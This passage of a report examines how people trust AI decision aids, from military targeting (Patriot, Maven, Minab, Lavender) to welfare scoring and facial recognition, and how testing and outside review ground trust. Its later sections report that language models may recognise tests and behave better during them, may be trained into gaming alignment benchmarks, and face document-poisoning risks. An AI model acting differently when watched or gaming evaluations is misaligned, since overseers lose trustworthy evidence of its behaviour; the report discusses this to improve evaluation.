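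| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The summary statistics in the paper give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. On either set of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often.)

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and calibrated their trust better, perhaps because West Point teaches them about AI. A simpler explanation for the raw switching rates is that the cadets were better at the task. When advice is right only half the time, someone who is right 77% of the time alone should nearly always ignore it, while someone who is right 52% of the time loses little by following it. The rounds that counted were harder than the practice rounds, but the cadets probably kept some of their lead. This explanation would fit the pooled evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues that people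 work best with AI when they are good at the task themselves.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both advisers. The cadets relied on assurance, which the British officials also asked for. This is usually wise outside an experiment, but here the "extensively" tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The description made cadets readier to follow wrong advice as well as right advice, so a supplier's claim about testing is useful only if someone has checked it.

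Neither experiment gave participants a reason for the advice, so neither measures the effect of explanations. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. Cadets are not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues say research on serving personnel is limited. They cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on its use and oversight.

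### Where stated trust and behaviour differ

The cadets and the public had almost the same trust scores, but one group changed its answers about half as often as the other. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people and the cadets disagreed, yet neither group showed a significant preference between the AI's advice and the human analyst's. An agency that had only the questionnaires would have wrongly expected the two groups to rely on advice to a similar degree overall and to differ clearly in how they treated machines.

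In the laboratory study of meal choices described earlier, people coped best with the AI's mistakes when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. The British officials wanted both interpretable outputs and corroborating evidence, but explanations may lead people to check less of the evidence. When Warren and colleagues put documents beside an AI's verdict in a laboratory experiment, people who also received an explanation opened fewer of them.

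Interviews are still the better way to learn some things. In the tabletop exercise, officials without technical knowledge dropped out of parts of the discussion, which an accuracy score would not have shown. Interviews can also show why staff don't use a good system, or which missing fact, such as the date of the last test, keeps them from acting. They are a weak guide to which display will help analysts catch false labels, because analysts can't report errors they didn't notice.

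### What Directive 203 requires of an analyst

Intelligence professionals have a formal standard for what makes a conclusion worth accepting. The US version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, was a response to a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate that wrongly assessed Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress required the intelligence community to make someone responsible for sound analysis, and the directive followed in 2007. It calls for analysis that is objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and sets nine standards for how analysts should reason and write.

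McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, examined whether generative AI could meet them. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper at Harvard, did so partly because the directive makes no explicit mention of technology. Four of the nine standards bear most directly on the launcher label:

| Standard | What the analyst might report | What the analyst needs |
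|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | The label comes from this morning's radar image and a classifier that the agency tested on 200 woodland scenes | The test record |
| Express and explain uncertainty | The vehicle is probably a launcher, since 70% of such labels were right in those tests | Error rates for similar images |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | The image shows a long tube (information); the enemy has no decoys in this area (assumption); the vehicle is a launcher (judgement) | The image and other reporting |
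| Analyse alternatives | A fuel truck could also carry a long pipe, but would probably not park this far from a road | Knowledge of both vehicles |

The analyst could write all of this without knowing why the software chose "launcher". The directive requires analysts to argue soundly and be honest about the limits of their argument. A tested classifier can support such an argument much as a radar or a human source with a known record can. An explanation would help if it drew attention to an assumption the analyst had missed.

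Language models raise the difficulty, because they can write the argument itself. McMahon set out conditions that such a tool would have to meet under the third and fourth standards, and illustrated them with a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The report records that the suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" has already turned facts into an interpretation. The tool should instead:

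- cite the original report and mark any wording it takes directly from it;
- list the facts separately from any claim that they suggest counter-surveillance;
- cite a source for what counter-surveillance driving looks like, so that the analyst can judge whether it applies;
- revise its conclusion if a later report shows that someone else was driving;
- offer a plausible alternative and explain why it is less persuasive.

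These conditions would make the argument much easier to check, but they would not ensure that it was faithful to how the model produced its answer. An analyst who relies on the model to identify the assumption that the rest of the argument depends on may get a list of tidy assumptions that had no part in producing the answer.

McMahon also proposed amending the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would make clear who is responsible for a mistake. But analysts may find it hard to separate their own views from the tool's suggestions, and McMahon cites studies in which office workers let AI replace their own judgement. Someone who has read a fluent draft can probably defend it sincerely without having checked it.

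Analysts could at least tell readers, in a caveat in the report, that AI had played a part, but McMahon notes that they may not know when software used earlier in the process has shaped their material. A later rule, from October 2024, required a warning to readers when analysis was based only on AI. It ended in June 2026, when the president rescinded the framework containing it.

### Training analysts or explaining conclusions

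McMahon argues that analysts must be able to understand and explain how an AI tool reached its results, and wants such tools to follow the principles of Phillips and colleagues, which include giving explanations that correctly reflect the system's process. Otherwise, in McMahon's view, analysts are unlikely to trust the tools or use them successfully.

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, puts the emphasis on training. Analysts do not need to know how to build or operate AI tools, but they should be able to answer three sets of questions about any output:

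- What kinds of question can this tool address, and does the decision-maker need an answer to one of them?
- What data did its developers train it on, and how similar are the data in the present case?
- What does the output represent: a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal relationship? What limits its reliability?

From the first question, the launcher analyst could learn whether a score of 90% is the model's estimate of probability or an uncalibrated number that only ranks vehicles from least to most launcher-like. Without knowing which, the analyst might report far too much certainty. From the second, the analyst could learn whether the training images included woodland. A warning about unusual cases helped in the apartment experiments, which gives some support for asking the second question.

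Ellison distinguishes two kinds of AI output that require different amounts of analyst training. Some tools speed up work that analysts could do themselves, such as sorting photographs. A unit can check a sample of this output by hand, so analysts need only modest extra training. Other tools find patterns that no analyst could have found alone. Analysts cannot easily compare these outputs with human work, and the models behind them may be impossible to interpret, so evaluating them takes much more knowledge. A companion paper, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), explains the technical foundations to analysts who lack a technical background.

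Ellison argues that leaving the matter to specialists would not be enough. Developers may have a commercial interest in making tools seem impressive, and their training may be too narrow to question what an output means. Ellison also worries about outputs that match what analysts already expect, because these get the least scrutiny.

The two demands overlap, since McMahon also calls for AI training across the intelligence community. They differ on what analysts should do when nobody can explain a particular output. Under McMahon's stricter demand, they should probably not rely on it, while Ellison would let them use it if they understood the tool's purpose, data and limits. Ellison's position is more practical for now, because current interpretability methods do not scale, as DARPA's researchers acknowledge. But analysts cannot tell which of a tool's labels are wrong just from understanding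 the tool in general.

Neither paper tests its proposal on analysts. In a trial, researchers could give one group Ellison's training, another explanations and a third both, then count how many right and wrong outputs each group accepted.

### Earning operators' trust in the US Air Force

According to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026), the Air Force was completing training material in May to bring all personnel to a baseline level of AI literacy. It expected the programme to make the force more efficient and effective. Given the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, it would be worth testing whether a baseline course makes airmen better at rejecting wrong advice or just more willing to take advice.

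*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, September 2026) reported that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) describes a panel on defence against drones at the Air and Space Cyber Conference that month, where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, said that airmen with only seconds to respond must trust their systems. In his example, an operator who knows that a directed-energy weapon will stop a drone can save scarce interceptor missiles. He expected people to approve the AI's actions at first and later only to start the process.

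Hiatt's company has an interest in that future, but he identified a real limit on explanations. An operator can't read one when a drone is seconds away, so any judgement they need has to come from earlier experience with the system.

Operators might get that experience from simulations and exercises. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports the view of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, that these will be key to building trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed planes meant to work with human crews. Operators will learn to trust the aircraft if it performs perfectly every time. They can also learn when to overrule it if instructors sometimes make it fail and show them afterwards what went wrong, and the Air Force can record whether they do.

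## Systems in use: military targeting and public administration

Air defence crews acted on automated judgements, with little time to check them, long before the drone weapons Hiatt described. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft that their software had mistaken for missiles. Official reviews describe what the crews saw and what they could have checked. The public has less information about most military systems in use today.

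### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air by radar, and its software classifies them. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to Kuwait when one battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. The battery sent the coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no reply came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

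The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a nearby battery's links and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting might have been enough. But if the aircraft had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The board also criticised the software's criteria as too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the kinds Iraq was likely to have.

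An explanation of the symbol would probably not have saved the Tornado. It might have listed the object's speed, its course towards the battery and its lack of response when challenged, all of which would also fit a real missile. A warning that friendly aircraft used that route would have been more useful.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It credited the system with eight certain successes and one probable one against nine Iraqi missiles. It also found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

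The panel accepted that a heavy missile attack would require this much automation. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the software had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft as a missile. If it made one such mistake in every million observations, three million observations would produce three false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would be wrong a quarter of the time. The panel recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

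### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports in one program. The United States relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools also helped build strike packages, which group targets with the forces to attack them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

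Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the department's account in May in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). He recalled that analysts once spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers wanted software to search the video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. They later worked with military users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement, he said that coordinating targeting in the region took hours instead of weeks.

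Stanley said AI can search large datasets faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately, but he gave no error rate and did not mention civilian casualties. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley called the result "magic on the battlefield" in September. Another official said at the same conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000. Neither these claims nor the user counts show how often Maven's recommendations were right or how often its users caught a wrong one.

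Strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days average about one every four minutes, but many teams worked at once, so this isn't the time a person spent on each. An Army targeting officer gave better evidence of that in a 2024 Bloomberg article, saying he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, his time per target would have fallen from two minutes to 45 seconds. The same article reported that soldiers in his corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. These figures are from two years before the Iran campaign, and the software may have improved a great deal since.

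Public accounts describe what Maven does in more detail than any reasons it displays. In the 2024 version, yellow boxes marked possible targets and blue boxes marked friendly forces and places not to strike. Personnel can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It is unclear whether recommendations in the Iran campaign came with written reasons, links to the underlying reports or the date someone last checked them.

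### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported the highest death toll, at least 175.

The New York Times reported in March that a military inquiry had reached a preliminary finding that the US was responsible for the strike. By early July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review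 tied to the strike. The inquiry's findings were still unpublished on 23 October, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

The accounts broadly agree that the United States had the building on file as a military site. In early versions, one person told the Washington Post that the target list had it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later accounts describe an outdated record. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, traces the error to data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When such data are old, officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency before a strike, since it supplies satellite imagery.

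Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information placed a school at the site. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems did not share information.

Accounts conflict on AI's role in the strike on the Minab school. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as an Iranian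 Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking that day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which sounds like the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision to strike. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered it.

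These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People let a record go out of date, software may have turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the recommendation without checking the site. Nobody has shown that Maven misread an image of the school. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software contributed by quickly passing on the outdated record in a form that staff trusted.

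In that case, a faithful explanation, such as "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility", would have been the same for a real barracks. The date of the last check would have been more useful, because an officer who saw that nobody had reviewed the entry for years would have had a reason to look at a recent photograph.

Lack of time is also a weaker excuse here than it would be for a mobile launcher. A school stays in place, so the planners could have checked the site before the war. If comparing old and new images took 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

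Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares every entry with recent imagery could catch errors like this one. But if it uses the same old records as the system it is checking, agreement between the two would be little evidence that an entry is correct.

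### Whether human approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI. They argued that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern applies to software that advises a person as well as to weapons that select and engage targets themselves.

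This was probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission listed witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Most came from advocacy or research groups outside government, and none of those listed was a serving Pentagon official.

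The Pentagon says AI helps commanders decide better and faster. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring that its advantages extend to "targeting cycles", as Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. Speed can leave more time for judgement if software does the searching and people use the saved hours for checking, but it leaves less if commanders use those hours to strike more targets. With 45 seconds per target, an officer can notice an obvious mistake on the screen but can hardly look for evidence anywhere else.

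According to Common Dreams, House Democrats asked Hegseth in a March letter whether, if AI had identified the school as a target, a human had verified "the accuracy of this target". Someone can approve a target without verifying it, and a rule that requires a human decision does not by itself require verification. One critic, Tsotniashvili, made a similar point about a bill that would write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. He told Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) that oversight should be "meaningful rather than ceremonial", and that the bill might preserve only the appearance of human control.

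### Allegations about Israel's Lavender system

The commission's record includes a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine, about an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

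The officers said that the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. After the approval, the army reportedly did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen a name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

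That check could catch only one kind of mistake. The sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. A man in any of these groups would have passed the check. Showing officers the reason for a flag might not have helped much either, since "uses a phone linked to a known militant" would be true of both the militant and the phone's next owner. An officer would have needed time to find out who was using the phone now.

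The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said its information systems are only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the military has been able to inspect the system or its records, so the details rest on the officers' testimony. That testimony is specific and comes from several people, but the military disputes their account of how much checking took place, which is the point that matters for this report.

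### Risk scores without reasons in the Dutch benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being incorrect. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why an application had a high score.

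Reviewers could check an application by asking parents for contracts, invoices and proof of income. However, a high score with no reason attached gave them nothing specific to confirm or rule out. Such a score can only suggest that something is wrong, and a reviewer who searches a complicated application for long enough will often find a missing signature or a small miscalculation. Under the strict rules of the time, these mistakes could cost a family its entire benefit, and parents had to repay sums that ran to tens of thousands of euros.

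The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. An explanation that listed "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons would have barely helped a caseworker judge whether a particular parent had filled in the form correctly, but it could have led someone to challenge the model years earlier.

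The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because officials also selected families for investigation in other ways, and the demand for full repayment came from the law and how the authorities and courts applied it. Nobody can say how many families would have avoided harm if caseworkers had seen reasons for the scores.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

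Police facial recognition compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. An investigator sees these candidates beside the original picture but can still be misled, because a search of millions of photographs is likely to find somebody who resembles the suspect, even if the suspect isn't in the database. A false match may look as much like the original picture as a true one does.

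Robert Williams was arguably the first American known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match. In 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours over watches stolen from a shop in 2018. The match report stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the shop's video but had not seen the theft in person.

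The line-up was not independent confirmation, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with the same video. The two matching assessments in the used-car experiment could mislead in the same way. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

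Police had time to investigate, since more than a year passed between the theft and the arrest. In January 2025, a Washington Post investigation identified eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches. In six of the cases, police had not checked the person's alibi, which is useful evidence because it does not depend on facial resemblance. The Post could count only the cases that came to light, and many departments do not record or disclose their use of the technology, so the error rate remains unknown.

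### Child-welfare staff who overrode faulty scores

Staff sometimes catch a system's mistakes without an explanation of its output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff are expected to investigate reports with the very highest scores unless a supervisor agrees to an exception.

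For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

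The display gave staff no reasons that could have exposed the fault. But they had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If a family with little history received a very high score, anyone who had read the file could see the mismatch. Later interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) support this reading. Staff said they relied on details of the case that the model could not take into account, and some tried to learn how it behaved by guessing the score before they saw it.

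In the 2020 study, a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, regardless of whether the child turned out to be safe or in danger. Staff might be good at noticing a miscalculated score but much worse at noticing when a correctly calculated one is inaccurate for a family. The study is still unusually good evidence from real work because the fault changed the scores without changing the families, much as an experimenter might have done.

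### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of explanations

| Case | What the user saw | Time to decide | Other information within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | A missile symbol | About one minute | Little, with communications equipment missing |
| Maven, Minab | Reportedly a recommended site | Unknown | Recent imagery, public information, a 2019 note |
| Lavender (alleged) | A name marked as a suspect | About 20 seconds | Raw intelligence, seldom consulted |
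| Dutch benefits | A high-risk case, without reasons | No urgent deadline | The family's documents |
| Facial recognition, Williams | A similar face | More than a year | Alibi and other police work |
| Child-welfare hotline | A score from 1 to 20 | Enough to read the file | The caller's account and family records |

The hotline staff had information that did not come from the model, and using it was already part of their job. In most of the other cases, such information existed but nobody used it to test the output. Extra time helped only when people used it to check the output against that information, as the Williams case shows. A heavy workload makes such checks less likely, because an officer with hundreds of targets to approve has to take time from one to examine another.

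These cases don't show what effect better explanations would have had. The users mostly received no reasons for the output, and there is no comparable group who did. The cases also differ in many ways besides the display, including the law, training, stakes and data quality. In Minab alone, reports mention old records, disconnected databases, staff cuts, haste and overconfidence in the software, and correcting any one of these might have saved the school.

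Failures also attract inquiries, while ordinary successes leave little public record. If an analyst rejected a false Maven recommendation because its stated source looked old, the public would probably never hear of it. Comparing harm before and after a system's introduction avoids this problem, but other changes at the same time can affect the result. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. But President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the increase may be due more to policy than to software.

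The Allegheny fault suggests how an agency could get a clearer answer from systems already in use. The agency could show half of its teams the source and date of each record behind a recommendation, leave the other half with the old display, and log which recommendations each group rejects. For fixed sites such as buildings, later imagery would often show which recommendations had been wrong.

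## Testing, records and outside review as other grounds for trust

If an agency recorded which recommendations its staff rejected and later found out which recommendations were wrong, it would know its system's error rate even if nobody could explain any of the outputs. Supporters of assurance argue that such evidence can justify trust without explanations. It can justify using a system for a certain kind of work, but whether it justifies acting on a particular output depends on how closely that case resembles the cases tested.

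### What a test result can support

A test measures the error rate for a particular kind of case under stated conditions. Suppose an agency tests the launcher software on 1,000 radar images whose contents it already knows, and the software labels 950 correctly. If a new image comes from the same sort of place, season and sensor, and the analyst knows nothing else about it, the analyst can reasonably estimate a 95% chance that its label is right.

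But the analyst usually does know something else, such as where the vehicle is:

| Setting | Test images | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 960 | 934 | 97.3% |
| Woodland | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The software labels only 40% of vehicles at the edge of a wood correctly, so its label for such a vehicle is more likely wrong than right. The 95% overall accuracy also depends on the mix of images in the test. If the enemy moves half of its vehicles into woodland, overall accuracy falls to about 69% (0.5 × 97.3% + 0.5 × 40%), although the software has not changed.

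With only 40 woodland images, the true accuracy in woodland could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. The figure for open country is accurate to within about one percentage point. The agency would need about 370 woodland images to get within five points. The rarest cases tend to have the least dependable figures because they have the fewest test images. Dividing the images further, into woodland in snow or woodland at a low radar angle, might leave three test images or none. No test gives the error rate for one particular vehicle on one particular morning, so someone has to choose a group of past cases that is similar enough to the current case and large enough to give a dependable figure.

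A system that passes every test may still make errors. If it makes no errors in n independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A program that never mistook a school for a barracks in 300 tests could still do so in up to about 1% of such cases. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without an error.

Results like these are a good basis for deciding where to use the software. The agency could let it sort images of open country and send every woodland label to an analyst for a full check. This rule would catch wrong woodland labels even when the software was confident in them, which a rule based on its confidence would not. A short note beside the label, such as "woodland: 16 of 40 right in testing", would also help the analyst, and is better evidence about the label than a heatmap of the tube.

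### Nguyen's case for assurance

Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues for this approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published four days after the president signed NSPM-11. He starts from the government's dependence on private companies, which built the models and the computing centres. The government cannot replicate these or easily do without them, so it has to "build the means to trust" technology it did not design.

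In Nguyen's reading, the memorandum does this partly through contracts and partly through testing. Alongside the ban on disabling systems without approval, the government offers suppliers lucrative work and research partnerships, and it brings in several rivals so that it does not depend on one. Agencies should test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models on a voluntary basis. The new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract.

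Nguyen accepts that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Agencies therefore need independent evaluation, standard methods, a dedicated test range, and the staff and computing power to run them. Nguyen wants Congress to fund this work and write the assurance and accountability measures into law.

This is a sound answer for an agency deciding whether to buy a system. It is weaker once the system is in use, because someone has to notice a fault in time to cut the system off. Agencies ordered to adopt AI quickly also have a motive to pass the systems they test, so the evaluators' independence is important.

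In the study Michael Horowitz co-wrote, West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as "extensively" tested, although its advice was no better. Analysts given only an assurance certificate could likewise rely more on software that is no more accurate. Separate figures for open country and woodland would give them a reason to rely on the software more on one terrain than the other.

### When test results stop applying

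Models, data and users' behaviour change after a test, and enemies adapt, according to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, which publishes the views of national security professionals. The commentary recommends logging, reviews of outputs, and clear thresholds for pausing or removing a tool.

Suppose a unit draws 50 labels at random each week and checks them fully, which takes just over eight hours at ten minutes each. It should find two or three errors if the software is 95% accurate, and about ten if accuracy has dropped to 80%. If the unit set a threshold of seven errors for pausing the software, it would pause software that was still 95% accurate in about 1% of weeks, and would detect a drop to 80% within the first week about 90% of the time.

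The method works only if someone can find out what the vehicles were. It is also slow, so an enemy who deployed decoys could fool the software until the next check, and decoys used only on one important day might never appear in the sample. Automatic monitoring is faster but harder to interpret, because a sudden rise in launcher labels could mean decoys, a fault or a real increase in launchers.

Systems that retrieve documents can fail without any change to the model if the collection is out of date or someone has planted a false report in it. The Cipher Brief's commentary therefore recommends tests with poisoned documents and invented citations. It also describes a failure that no accuracy score would reveal, in which a tool correctly summarizes files for someone who lacks clearance to read them.

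A language model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Training can also distort scores. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that measure alignment, how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

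An agency can reduce the problem by adding old cases with known answers to the normal queue, in the usual format, so that nothing obvious marks them as tests to the model or the analyst. This would measure how well the model and analyst perform together, which a supplier's benchmark cannot do.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons for looking beyond tests of a finished model. Some dangerous behaviour can occur while a company is still using the model internally, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo concludes that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. It has an interest in that conclusion because it evaluates AI systems, but a government buyer faces the same problem, since testing the software alone cannot show whether anyone responds to its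 alarms.

### METR's review of a safety claim

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed one such set of claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

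The reason for agreement matters because it can stop applying as models change. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the same argument will not cover a much more capable successor, though a good safeguard might still work for that model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Access to the internal version still mattered because examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

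METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different danger, that a model could automate research and development. It agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report did not establish this. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had come out since, including its own tests of the model.

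In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An official told only that outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic each time would miss most of this. The reviews resemble the case of a correct launcher label with a bad reason. The conclusion may be right, but the argument for it would be a poor guide to whether the next conclusion is right. The reviews also don't give an agency an error rate for its own work, since a model with a low risk of causing catastrophe could still often misread intelligence reports.

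### Embedded assessors and what they may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

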